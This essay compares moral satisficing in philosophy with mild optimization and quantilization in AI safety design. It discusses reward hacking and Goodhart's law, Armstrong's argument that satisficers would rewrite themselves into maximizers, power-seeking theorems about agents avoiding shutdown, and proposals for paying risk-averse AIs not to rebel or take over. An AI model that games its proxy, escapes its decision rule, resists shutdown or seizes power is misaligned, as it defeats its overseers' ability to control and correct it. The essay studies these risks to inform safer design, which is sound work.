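# Moral satisficing compared with mild optimization and quantilization in AI design

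## What are satisficing, mild optimization and quantilization?

Satisficing, mild optimization and quantilization are ways of choosing in which an agent settles for less than the highest-scoring option. "Satisficing" comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for decision-makers who stop looking once they find something good enough. Moral philosophers later borrowed the word for the view that a person may sometimes do less good than they could without doing wrong. Mild optimization and quantilization come from AI safety, where researchers worry that a powerful system pursuing a slightly wrong goal as hard as it can will do a great deal of damage.

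### Expected value and the maximizer

The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For an action a, this is Σ P(o | a) × v(o), where the sum runs over the outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a, and v(o) is the value of o. A charity dinner with an 80% chance of raising $10,000 and a 20% chance of raising nothing has an expected value of $8,000. A letter campaign certain to raise $7,000 has an expected value of $7,000.

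A maximizer is an agent that always takes the available action with the highest expected score. It would hold the dinner even if the letters were certain to raise $7,999. If the score captured everything that mattered, there would be little wrong with this, since any other choice would be worse in expectation. But designers can rarely write down such a score.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Designers give an AI a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what they want. An AI can score well on the proxy without doing what they want. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects several cases. An agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners maximized its score by circling in one spot to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures selected for walking speed evolved large legs and fell over,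 which briefly made them very fast.

Developers of language models usually learn the proxy from human judgments. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a "reward model" to predict those judgments, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a proxy as misspecified whenever it fails to rank outputs in the order that the true objective would. Training on such a proxy often produces a model that looks good under evaluation but misses what the developers wanted, and seldom one that visibly collapses.

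Economists noticed the same problem earlier. Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy in 1975, remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularized it a year later, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

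*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a small numerical example in which a text generator can produce three outputs. The proxy gives 60% weight to an output's true acceptability and 40% to a spurious feature that happens to raise the reward model's score.

| Output | Probability before optimization | True acceptability | Proxy score |
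|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

This proxy would look fairly good in a check on ordinary outputs, because it correctly ranks A above B and C rarely appears. But a maximizer always produces C, which has a true acceptability of 0.4. The generator's outputs average about 0.74 without optimization, so optimizing the proxy makes them worse.

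There is more than one way for this to happen. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, takes four mechanisms from earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

- *Regressional*: the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so the selected options disappoint. A basketball coach who drafts on height alone gets a team that is less good than its height would suggest.
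- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together, but raising one does not raise the other. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
- *Extremal*: strong optimization reaches options unlike any on which the correlation held.
- *Adversarial*: some agent deliberately manipulates the proxy.

Extremal failure matters most here because it gives little warning. The proxy can work well under weak optimization and then fail abruptly under strong optimization, as it does with output C. Typical options avoid this problem, which is why the idea of optimizing less hard is appealing.

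El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the harm to expect from optimizing a proxy depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often the gap between proxy and goal is very large. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the proxy too far is merely useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The strong form is more likely when the error has a long tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but still too frequent to ignore.

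Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also found experimental support in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where they optimized against an imperfect reward model and graded the results with a better one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes the pattern, in which the learned score can keep rising while true preference levels off and eventually falls. The experiments did not cover adversarial failure, because the models then were too weak to manipulate their proxy on purpose. Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating to models that could.

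Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a more general argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They compare two robots that know nothing about what the designer wants. One runs an untrained neural network, so it falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and maximizes an arbitrary objective, so it might rearrange the world beyond recognition. The untrained robot is much safer. Their main theorem concerns a highly capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy over outcomes. To keep such an agent from causing a catastrophe, the designer must supply an amount of information that grows with the number of bits needed to single out a safe outcome and the number of safe outcomes needed as fallbacks, since most will turn out to be unattainable. For an AI that maintains software, they loosely estimate this amount at terabytes multiplied by millions or billions.

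The proof makes the strong assumption that learning the worth of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting similar outcomes share a value, and argue that the burden can remain prohibitive. They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". Under a weak condition, however little information the designer supplies, some proxy and some positive amount of optimization together do better than acting uninformed. This is an existence result, so the designer still has to find the proxy and work out how much to optimize it.

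### The fundraising example

Most of the arithmetic below uses one invented case. A charity asks an AI to choose one of 1,000 fundraising plans. A typical human fundraiser would be equally likely to pick any of them. The AI ranks the plans by estimated proceeds. The top-ranked plan is a fraud that would do 1,000 units of harm to the people it deceives, and the other 999 plans do no harm.

The proxy is estimated proceeds, which track something the charity wants but leave out the harm. An AI that picks a plan at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the fraud, so the expected harm is 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1. A maximizer is certain to pick the fraud and do 1,000 units of harm.

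The numbers are simplified. Real harms would be spread over many plans and would be hard to count. It is more realistic that the fraud ranks first, because a plan that ignores honesty can use more ways of raising money than a plan that respects it. A charity that knew about the fraud could remove it from the list, so the case assumes that nobody has noticed it. Marklund and colleagues make the same point about proxies in general. They argue that designers can usually fix any one failure they have identified, but that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

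### Settling for less than the most

Moral satisficing is the view that an act can be permissible because its results are good enough, even if a better act was available. Michael Slote is the philosopher most closely associated with it. Suppose a volunteer raises $20,000 with an honest plan when another plan, equally honest and no riskier to anyone, would have raised $25,000. On this view, the volunteer may have done nothing wrong. The view covers what the volunteer is permitted to do, but not how they chose the plan.

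Search-stopping satisficing is Simon's rule of examining options until one meets a preset threshold, then taking it. The threshold is the amount of value an action must reach to count as good enough. With a threshold of $20,000, the AI would go through the plans in some order and take the first with estimated proceeds of at least that much.

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without pushing its score to the extreme. In a research agenda for AI safety, Taylor and colleagues (2016) describe wanting a system that would just "not try so hard". Giving a system a modest goal does not guarantee this. A system told to make only 1,000 paperclips might still use all its resources to make sure that it really made 1,000 and that its sensors were working. Game developers already use a form of mild optimization when they limit how far ahead a computer opponent searches so that people can enjoy playing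 against it. But the term names an aim, and in 2016 Taylor and colleagues could not point to a settled way to measure how hard a system optimizes. Mild optimization is also called "soft optimization". *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a report from a project on agents that meet constraints rather than maximize, uses that phrase for both quantilization and satisficing.

A quantilizer is one design for a mild optimizer. It ranks actions by expected score and draws at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a typical human, would take each action. In the fundraising case, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws evenly from the 100 top-ranked plans. Jessica Taylor proposed the design at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, and showed that it keeps expected harm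 within a fixed multiple of the expected harm of drawing from the whole base distribution. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, because the score directs it towards useful and perhaps novel plans while the base distribution keeps it to fairly ordinary ones.

The same announcement describes quantilization as a formalization of "satisficing", defined as choosing actions that reach some minimum expected utility. This threshold sense of the word implies nothing about what anyone is morally permitted to do. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) likewise group satisficers and quantilizers as ways to limit the amount of optimization. They expect the restriction to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile as a safety measure. So the AI literature already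 treats "satisficing" as a technique to be judged by what it prevents and how much it reduces performance.

### Optimization pressure

To compare how hard these rules optimize, this report defines a rule's optimization pressure as the largest factor by which it raises any action's probability above the base distribution. This is the largest value of P(a)/B(a) over all actions, where P(a) is the probability of action a under the rule and B(a) is its probability under the base distribution.

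In the fundraising case, each plan starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Drawing at random leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the pressure is 1. Drawing evenly from the top 100 raises the probability of each of those plans to 1 in 100, a pressure of 10. The maximizer raises one plan from 1 in 1,000 to certainty, a pressure of 1,000, and multiplies the expected harm by the same factor. If a rule ever selects an action that has zero probability under the base distribution, the pressure has no upper limit.

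This measure ignores effort, so a maximizer that finds the top plan in a second exerts as much optimization pressure as one that needs a month. Marklund and colleagues use the phrase differently, to mean the weight an agent puts on its proxy relative to a penalty for straying from a baseline. Their penalty is an average over everything the agent might do, so an agent can make one action many times likelier and incur only a small penalty, provided the action remains rare. The largest-factor measure counts the whole increase, which suits cases where a single plan causes all the harm.

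### The question

A permission to do less and a limit on optimization can result in the same behaviour. Both allow an agent to choose the fiftieth-ranked plan over the top-ranked one, and people defend both by saying that the fiftieth is good enough.

There are two reasons for doubt, however. First, when the volunteer raises $20,000 instead of $25,000, someone goes without the other $5,000, so raising more really would have been better. Moral satisficing excuses that loss. The AI's top-ranked plan, by contrast, is better only according to a score that its designers have reason to distrust, and passing it over spares the donors a fraud. Second, moral satisficing still allows the volunteer to go on to $25,000, whereas a limit on optimization works by keeping the AI from reliably choosing the top-ranked plan.

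## How does stopping a search early differ from a moral permission to do less than the best?

Herbert Simon proposed satisficing for people who cannot work out which option is best. In the 1980s Michael Slote applied the word to people who know which option is best and turn it down. The two kinds of satisficer are easy to confuse because both end up with something good enough.

### Simon's model

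Standard theories of rational choice require a person to list the possible outcomes of every action, assign each outcome a value, and usually assign each a probability as well. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), found no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity do this, or that they could.

In his simpler model, the agent gives an outcome a value of 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. It finds a set S′ of satisfactory outcomes and looks for an action a whose possible outcomes, S(a), are all in S′.

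The charity can send letters that are certain to raise $7,000 or hold a risky dinner with an expected value of $8,000. A maximizer would hold the dinner. If $7,000 is satisfactory, Simon's rule selects the letters, because the dinner might raise nothing. The rule makes no use of probabilities, as Byron notes in *Satisficing and Maximizing* (2004). It is therefore stricter than the minimum expected utility that MIRI had in mind when it called quantilization a form of satisficing, since the dinner would meet a $7,000 minimum on expected value. If only $9,000 would satisfy the charity, neither plan passes and the rule doesn't settle the choice. Simon accepted this, and suggested that an agent who keeps failing will lower its standard or look for more options.

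Stopping a search early can save a great deal of effort. Simon tried this on two positions from the middle of a chess game. There are about 10²⁴ legal sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each player. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position.

Simon also considered cases in which the agent examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate usually plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. Simon admitted that such choices are hard to predict, because he had no theory of the order in which people examine their options. The order is clearer in a house sale, since the buyers arrive one after another.

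Simon anticipated the objection that a house seller who regards anything above $15,000 as satisfactory would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. He replied that the seller may have to accept or refuse one offer before seeing the next. He added that a coarse rating can approximate a finer one if extra money matters less and less to the seller. Neither reply justifies taking the $16,000 when both offers are available at once.

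The seller's best threshold on any day, derived in an appendix to the paper, is the price the seller can expect after refusing that day's offers and setting the later thresholds as well as possible. Suppose the seller has three days, and each day brings one offer that is equally likely to be $12,000, $17,000 or $19,000. On the last day the seller must take that day's offer, which averages $16,000. On the second day, the seller should therefore accept anything above $16,000. With this strategy, a seller who reaches the second day can expect about $17,300, so on the first day the seller should refuse $17,000 and accept only $19,000.

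This seller takes the first offer above a threshold and is still a maximizer. But calculating the threshold requires almost complete information about future offers. Simon expected a seller without this information to start with a high price and adjust it as offers came in.

Simon's case for satisficing rests on limits of knowledge and computation. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he listed the main ones: people do not know all the alternatives, are uncertain about outside events, and cannot calculate the consequences. He argued that the same limits keep people from ending a search exactly when further searching would cost more than it is worth, because they would have to estimate the costs and returns of searching in a situation already too complicated for them. He allowed that a threshold that adjusts to experience might, in the long run,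 lead to the same choices as optimizing with search costs included. None of this is a reason to reject the best option when one knows what it is.

A 1956 sequel extended the idea to animals. Collins (2012), in *Simon's Models of My Life*, quotes a passage from Simon's autobiography in which Simon recalls showing that simple choice rules could keep an organism alive while it searched an uncertain environment to meet several needs with no common measure.

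Some machine learning researchers still use "satisficing" in roughly Simon's sense. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The agent scores each option by ρ × (r − S), where ρ is the share of past trials spent on that option, r is the option's average reward, and S is the threshold. While every option falls short of S, this formula favours options the agent has rarely tried, so the agent keeps exploring. Once an option exceeds S, the agent keeps choosing options that meet the threshold.

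If the threshold S lies halfway between the expected rewards of the best and second-best options, only the best one qualifies, so satisficing is the same as optimizing. Shinriki and colleagues use satisficing as a method of finding good options, but they still grade their agent by the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best one.

### Two reasons to stop looking

Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, distinguishes between two people who might stop a search at the same moment. Schmidtz counts the one who stops because looking further isn't worth the effort as an optimizer, though a subtle one. Only the one who stops because the option in hand is good enough is a satisficer.

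An optimizer stops searching when the probability of finding something better, multiplied by the gain from finding it, is less than the cost of continuing to look. Suppose a volunteer has an honest plan that would raise $20,000 for a charity, and thinks another day of planning has a 10% chance of producing one that would raise $5,000 more. The expected gain is $500. An optimizer stops if a day of planning costs the charity $800 and continues if it costs $100. A satisficer with a threshold of $20,000 stops in both cases and does not need to know the probability, gain or cost.

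Schmidtz thinks satisficing is often rational, because people have many goals and the time they spend on one leaves less for the others. He mentions an acquaintance, Jay Rosenberg, who resolved to take the first house with at least 85% of the features on his list. The first house he looked at scored 85%, and he bought it. Even for a choice between brands of toothpaste, working out the best moment to stop comparing could take more effort than the choice deserves. So people who want their lives as a whole to go as well as possible will satisfice about many parts of them.

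This defence applies only when someone is searching for options. When someone already knows all the options and how they rank, Schmidtz finds it hard to see the point of choosing a lower-ranked one.

### Slote's further step

Slote defended that kind of choice in his 1984 paper "Satisficing Consequentialism". In one of his examples, a person has to sell a house before moving away. The seller wants a good price, based on things like what the house originally cost and what similar houses have sold for, and is content with an offer that reaches it. The seller does not try to get the most that anyone would pay.

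An economist could explain the sale by the cost and worry of waiting, but that explanation doesn't fit Slote's next example. Someone who has had a good lunch is sitting beside a refrigerator full of free snacks in the middle of the afternoon. They would enjoy a snack, and they aren't dieting, too busy, or worried about spoiling their dinner. They turn it down anyway because they are fine as they are. Slote thinks this can be perfectly rational.

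He also pointed out how far this goes beyond economics. Simon's firm settles for a satisfactory return because it cannot identify the best one. But if the firm knows of several options above its standard, it takes the best of them. The house seller in Simon's appendix likewise accepts the highest offer when several acceptable bids arrive on the same day. Slote's satisficer may knowingly take a lower offer. Byron illustrates the difference with a person who has a bottle of Zinfandel and a bottle of Shiraz and would, at that moment, prefer the Zinfandel. On Slote's view, this person can rationally open the Shiraz if it is good enough.

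Slote then extended his argument to morality. Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. Consequentialists have usually also held that the right act is the one with the best consequences, but Slote argued that they can drop this requirement. If people may rationally settle for less than the best for themselves, morality might also allow them to do less than the best for others.

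Slote's example is a hotel manager who finds a poor family stranded outside with a broken-down car. She lets them have a cabin for free because she thinks it would be wrong not to. She goes down the list of cabins until she reaches one that is in good repair and large enough, and does not check whether a better one is empty. Slote thinks she has done all that morality requires.

Because the manager stops her search early, her conduct would also fit Simon's model. But Slote's reasoning would allow her to choose the same cabin even if she had seen the whole list. It also leaves room for acts that go beyond duty, which would be impossible if morality always demanded the best available act. Byron counts this among the attractions that Slote claimed for the view.

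### Pettit's reply

Philip Pettit, replying to Slote in the same 1984 symposium, argued that satisficing needs a further reason, because the fact that an option is good enough is a reason to take it but not a reason to take it rather than a better one.

*We Are Optimizers*, a later philosophy paper, makes a similar objection using another house sale. A seller called Moe has five offers, each 20% higher than the one before. All five remain open, and Moe cares only about the price. If he takes the fourth offer, he cannot defend his choice by its price, because the fifth offer is better than the fourth for the same reason that the fourth is better than the third. Suppose instead that he has some other reason to take the fourth offer, such as friendship with the buyer. If the friendship is worth more to him than the extra money, the fourth offer is the best one overall, and Moe has still optimized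 by taking it.

The same paper reinterprets a holiday example from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, who stayed on the Italian Riviera although she would have been happier in Rome. Suppose she has seven days left, each worth 10 units of enjoyment on the Riviera or 12 in Rome, and that travelling takes one day and subtracts 2 units for the hassle. Going to Rome then yields six days at 12 units, minus 2, for a total of 70. Seven days on the Riviera also total 70, so staying is as good as leaving. An observer who sees only that she stayed cannot tell whether she was satisficing.

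This objection is strong against the refused snack, where Slote deliberately removes every reason for refusing, but weaker against a moral permission. A volunteer who settles for a plan that raises $20,000, because the $25,000 plan would take up every weekend until Christmas, has a further reason. From an impartial point of view, the good done by the extra $5,000 would still outweigh that reason, but the permission lets the volunteer act on it. Philosophers disagree about which motives can count as such reasons, and Chris Tucker has given one account. A permission that required no such reason would face the complaint, which Slater reports in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, that it lets people do worse gratuitously.

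### One without the other

Someone with a duty to do their best can still stop searching early. An ambulance dispatcher ought to do as much as possible for the patient, but comparing every route would take minutes the patient may not have, so the dispatcher chooses the first fast route they find. If a colleague mentions a faster one before the ambulance leaves, the dispatcher has to switch.

A person can also search every option and still be permitted to choose less than the best. The volunteer could read all 1,000 fundraising plans, rank them correctly, and still be free to choose the one that leaves some weekends clear. Learning about a better plan does not remove that permission, but learning about a faster route does remove the dispatcher's excuse for using the slower one.

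### Which does an AI designer want?

Search costs are a poor basis for restraining an AI, because they fall as computing gets cheaper. Simon expected decision theory's advice to change as computers became more powerful. If scoring another fundraising plan costs almost nothing, an optimizer that takes search costs into account will score all 1,000 and choose the fraudulent one. The same system might have looked restrained in earlier tests, when scoring was expensive and it stopped after a few dozen plans.

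A fixed threshold ends the search however easy searching becomes, but the protection it gives depends on how the AI searches the plans. Suppose the threshold is $20,000, and 100 of the 1,000 plans, including the fraud, have estimated proceeds of at least that much. If the AI examines plans one at a time in random order, each of the 100 is equally likely to come up first. The fraud then has a 1% chance of being chosen, so the expected harm is 10, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

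Suppose the AI reads the plans in random batches of 100 and, like Simon's seller on a busy day, takes the highest-scoring plan in the first batch that contains an acceptable one. Almost every batch will contain one. The fraud has about a 10% chance of being in the first batch, where it would score highest, so the expected harm is about 100. If the AI reads all the plans at once, it is certain to choose the fraud, and the harm is 1,000. The threshold is the same in both cases, but the harm rises because the AI picks the highest-scoring plan it has seen, as Slote noticed Simon's firm does.

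A moral permission would not fix this, since it leaves the agent free to take the top-ranked plan every time.

In one respect, the person who refuses the snack is the better model for AI design. They pass over a higher-ranked option that is free and within reach, and a designer wants the same behaviour from an AI that can search easily. The designer can also answer Pettit, because distrust of the highest scores is a further reason to pass over the top-ranked plan. By the reasoning in *We Are Optimizers*, doing so then serves the designer's real goals better.

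But an AI that ranks plans by proceeds alone will put the fraud first whatever the designer believes about high scores, so the designer has to build the restraint into the rule for choosing a plan from the ranking.

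## Does a lower standard make an AI search less hard?

Asking an AI for less does not make it search less hard. Designers who worry about what an AI would do to raise as much money as possible could set a target of $20,000. They could cap the score, so that money beyond the target adds nothing, or they could let the AI carry out any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold. Only the second change allows the AI to search less hard, and it does not require the AI to do so.

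### Painting one car pink

A common example in AI safety is an AI whose job is to paint a car pink. It scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Painting a thousand cars scores no higher than painting one, so it might seem that the AI would paint one car and stop.

But the AI can never be certain that it has succeeded. The paint might peel, or the camera that checks the colour might be faulty. The AI's expected score is therefore the probability that at least one car is pink, and a plan with a probability of 0.9999 beats one with a probability of 0.999. A maximizer chooses the better plan even if it uses a thousand times as much paint, because the score doesn't depend on the amount of paint used.

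Painting more cars raises the probability. Suppose each car has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong. One car then gives an expected score of 0.999, two cars give 0.999999, and three give 0.999999999. Each extra car adds about a thousandth as much as the one before, but it always adds something, so a maximizer with no other goal would keep painting until it ran out of cars. The AI told to make only 1,000 paperclips had the same problem, since it could always do more to check its count.

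Designers could subtract a penalty for side effects, which would make the extra cars unattractive. But the AI would then try as hard to shrink the penalty as it had tried to make sure of the car. If their measure of side effects were slightly wrong, a maximizer would tend to find and exploit the mistake.

### Any plan that is good enough

Suppose instead that the AI may carry out any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. Painting one car and checking it once might give 0.97. The AI could stop after doing that, unlike a maximizer with a capped score.

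The same rule permits a plan with a 0.99999999 probability of success, however extreme the plan is, because that probability is also above 0.95. It also permits the AI to build a maximizer and hand over the job, which might be easier for the AI than doing the job directly.

Hard optimization can also enter through the many small intermediate choices involved in planning. At each one, taking the top-ranked option is about as easy as taking a random good one. An AI that takes the top-ranked option often enough will end up with an extreme plan, even though a plan at 0.95 would have been good enough.

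The rule also allows the AI to abandon it. Suppose the AI expects a score of 0.97 if it keeps the rule and 0.9999 if it rewrites itself as a maximizer. Both scores are acceptable, so it may do either. Researchers call such a rule reflectively consistent, because the agent approves of its own way of choosing, but not reflectively stable, because the agent has no reason to keep it. A maximizer does have a reason to keep its rule, since switching to another would usually lower its expected score. A quantilizer need not build a maximizer, because it limits how far it favours any plan that would be rare under its base distribution.

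### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, went further and argued that an AI able to improve itself would often take this option. His satisficer only needs its expected score to reach a threshold. With one point per paperclip and a threshold of 9, it can stop once it calculates a 90% chance that it has made ten paperclips.

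The argument starts from an inequality:

E(U | agent A maximizes U) ≥ E(U | agent A satisfices U)

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected score, E(U), while an otherwise identical satisficer sometimes makes a different one. The expected score is therefore at least as high in a world with the maximizer as in a world with the satisficer. Armstrong allows an exception when other agents punish maximizers.

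Suppose a satisficer has found a strategy that reaches its threshold. It could carry out the strategy itself, or it could rewrite itself as a maximizer, which would then reach the threshold. If the strategy is complicated and the rewriting is simple, the rewriting is easier. Armstrong concludes that, unless designers rule out every version of this move, they should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers.

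The inequality shows only that becoming a maximizer is acceptable whenever staying a satisficer is. To predict that a satisficer will become a maximizer, Armstrong must also assume that it prefers whatever is easier and that it can easily rewrite itself. A reader of the post asked why a satisficer whose expected score was already high enough wouldn't stay as it was.

Another reader, BruceyB, answered with a case in which a satisficer misses its threshold if it stays a satisficer. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, is about to go on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because 9 meets her threshold. Her expected score is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would hold out for the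 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so Sally can reach her threshold only by rewriting herself as a maximizer.

Sally could avoid the rewriting if she could choose a complete strategy beforehand and stick to it, because she would then commit to refusing the 9. Armstrong accepted this, but pointed out that such a satisficer would already be acting like a maximizer. That is true in this game because only the best strategy reaches an average of 9. If the losing prize were 9 instead of 8, Sally would average at least 9 whatever she did, and she could take either prize.

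When the threshold is hard to reach, a satisficer has to act like a maximizer. Lowering the threshold removes that need, but becoming a maximizer is still one of the acceptable options.

Another comment on Armstrong's post distinguishes thresholds from capped scores. An agent that needs an expected 9 paperclips would accept a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. But an agent whose score stops rising at 9 paperclips would regard the same gamble as almost worthless and make 9 paperclips instead. In fundraising, a one-in-a-million chance of $20 billion has an expected value of $20,000, so it would meet a $20,000 threshold, but it would be worth only two cents if the score were capped at $20,000.

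The capped score therefore handles long shots better. But as in the pink-car example, the agent still maximizes, so it will go to any length to make its 9 paperclips a little more certain.

### Power-seeking under many decision rules

A more general result gives reason to doubt that lower standards make an AI safe. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved that the tendency to seek power, previously shown for optimal agents, also holds for satisficers, some quantilizers and many other agents. "Seeking power" here roughly means moving to a position from which an agent can reach many different outcomes. Staying switched on counts, because an agent that has been off since the first step can't bring about anything else.

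They illustrate the result with the video game Pac-Man. In their example, Pac-Man eats a cherry, eats an apple, or runs into a ghost and dies, so two of the three possible outcomes require him to stay alive. The outcomes get scores of 10, 5 and 0, in each of the six possible orders. The maximizer takes the outcome that scores 10, while the satisficer picks at random from those that score at least 3.

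| Cherry | Apple | Ghost | Chance that the maximizer survives | Chance that the satisficer survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 50% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0% | 50% |

The maximizer favours survival under four of the six scorings and death under two. The satisficer favours survival under two scorings and is evenly split under the other four. A quantilizer that draws evenly from the top two of the three outcomes behaves the same way as this satisficer.

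The general theorem concerns a small set of outcomes, A, and a larger set, B, that contains n copies of A. A copy is a part of B that would match A if some outcomes swapped labels. In the Pac-Man case, A is the ghost, B is the two fruits, and n is 2. For any assignment of scores to outcomes, the reshufflings of those scores under which the agent is more likely to choose from B outnumber those under which it is more likely to choose from A by at least n to 1. If staying switched on gives an agent 500 times as many options in this sense, the ratio is at least 500 to 1.

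The proof requires the agent to be "retargetable", which means that changing the scores can redirect its choice from A to B. The agent doesn't have to choose well. Turner and Tadepalli show that any rule that depends only on the expected scores of the available options is retargetable, so even an agent that tries to get the lowest possible score has the same tendency. An agent that always runs into the ghost doesn't have this tendency, because changing the scores can't redirect its choice.

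For satisficers, then, changing the threshold cannot reverse the tendency. The result also has little to do with how hard an agent searches. Averaged over the six rows of the table, the maximizer and the satisficer both survive two-thirds of the time. An agent that ignored the scores and picked one of the three outcomes at random would survive just as often, because two of the three involve staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli include random choice among their examples, and it is hard to read the tendency as a drive for power when an agent with no goals shows it too.

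The result for quantilizers is narrower because it assumes a uniform base distribution, in which every option starts out equally likely. The proof does not cover a base distribution modelled on human behaviour, which would make some options far more likely than others.

Turner and Tadepalli also state that their results do not prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over people, but they think the danger grows with ability. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a weak learning algorithm never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can redirect it to anything outside. An algorithm that explores well can be redirected, and most rewards would lead it to leave the room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful training methods will generally be easier to redirect.

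In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticizes the 2021 theorem that this work extends, and expects many of the criticisms to apply to the extension too. One is that we can learn little about a particular agent from facts about reshuffled scores. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that values being shut down above everything else. It would avoid shutdown if its scores for shutdown and some other state were swapped, but it acts on the scores it actually has.

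Thorstad also describes a "Dreamland", which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reshufflings favour going there. Either designers can solve the problem by telling AIs about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same as being switched off. In the second case, the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

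These criticisms are strongest when designers know what an agent values. If they don't know what goal their training has produced, they can reasonably ask how many of the possible goals would make power useful. But they should then give more weight to the goals that training is likely to produce, whereas the theorem counts every reshuffling equally. The theorem does show that designers cannot rely on a lower threshold alone to remove the tendency.

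### Making large gains worth less

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill suggest training AIs that still maximize, but value each extra dollar, or unit of computing power, less than the one before. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100.

The proposal is for AIs that end up with goals their developers didn't intend and might rebel to pursue them. Thornley and MacAskill want developers to pay such AIs to cooperate. This would be very expensive if the AI cared equally about every dollar, because an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would then want more than half of it as payment.

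The recommended score is u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α controls how quickly extra money loses its value. With α = 0.01, $100 is worth about 0.63, $394 is worth about 0.98, and no fortune is worth more than 1. A 50% chance of owning the universe is therefore worth at most 0.5. A 51% chance of receiving $394 is worth slightly more, so the AI cooperates.

This score resembles the capped score in the pink-car example, except that it levels off gradually. In both cases, getting more eventually adds little or nothing to the score, so the AI concentrates on making sure of what it gets. This was the problem in the pink-car example, but Thornley and MacAskill make use of it, because an AI that mainly seeks certainty will cooperate as long as cooperation is the surer way to get something.

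The protection disappears when a rebellion is more likely to succeed. Suppose an AI is 99% confident that a rebellion would succeed and 98% confident that its developers would pay. Cooperation can then be worth at most 0.98, however much the developers offer, so the AI rebels. Thornley and MacAskill accept that their scheme would not restrain an AI this powerful. They hope to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could reveal that their goals are wrong or help with safety research.

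Making the AI as risk-averse as possible is also unsafe. Suppose it can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. It cooperates if its risk aversion α is 0.01, but steals if α is 0.1, because $10 then already has a utility of about 0.63 out of a maximum of 1.

The same score also makes an AI extremely cautious about losses. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. They warn that a risk-averse AI might disobey instructions if it thought obeying would slightly raise the risk of a catastrophe. They advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximizing welfare without constraints.

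Risk-averse AIs have one clear advantage over Armstrong's satisficer: they still maximize an expected score, so they have no obvious reason to rewrite themselves. When a reader of Forethought's newsletter brought up quantilizers, one of the authors noted that this kind of risk aversion is compatible with maximizing expected utility and that how to train a quantilizer remains an open problem. Thornley and MacAskill report early experiments in training for risk aversion, in which language models trained on small gambles carried much of their caution over to enormous ones, though imperfectly. These experiments can't safely include a real chance to take over the world.

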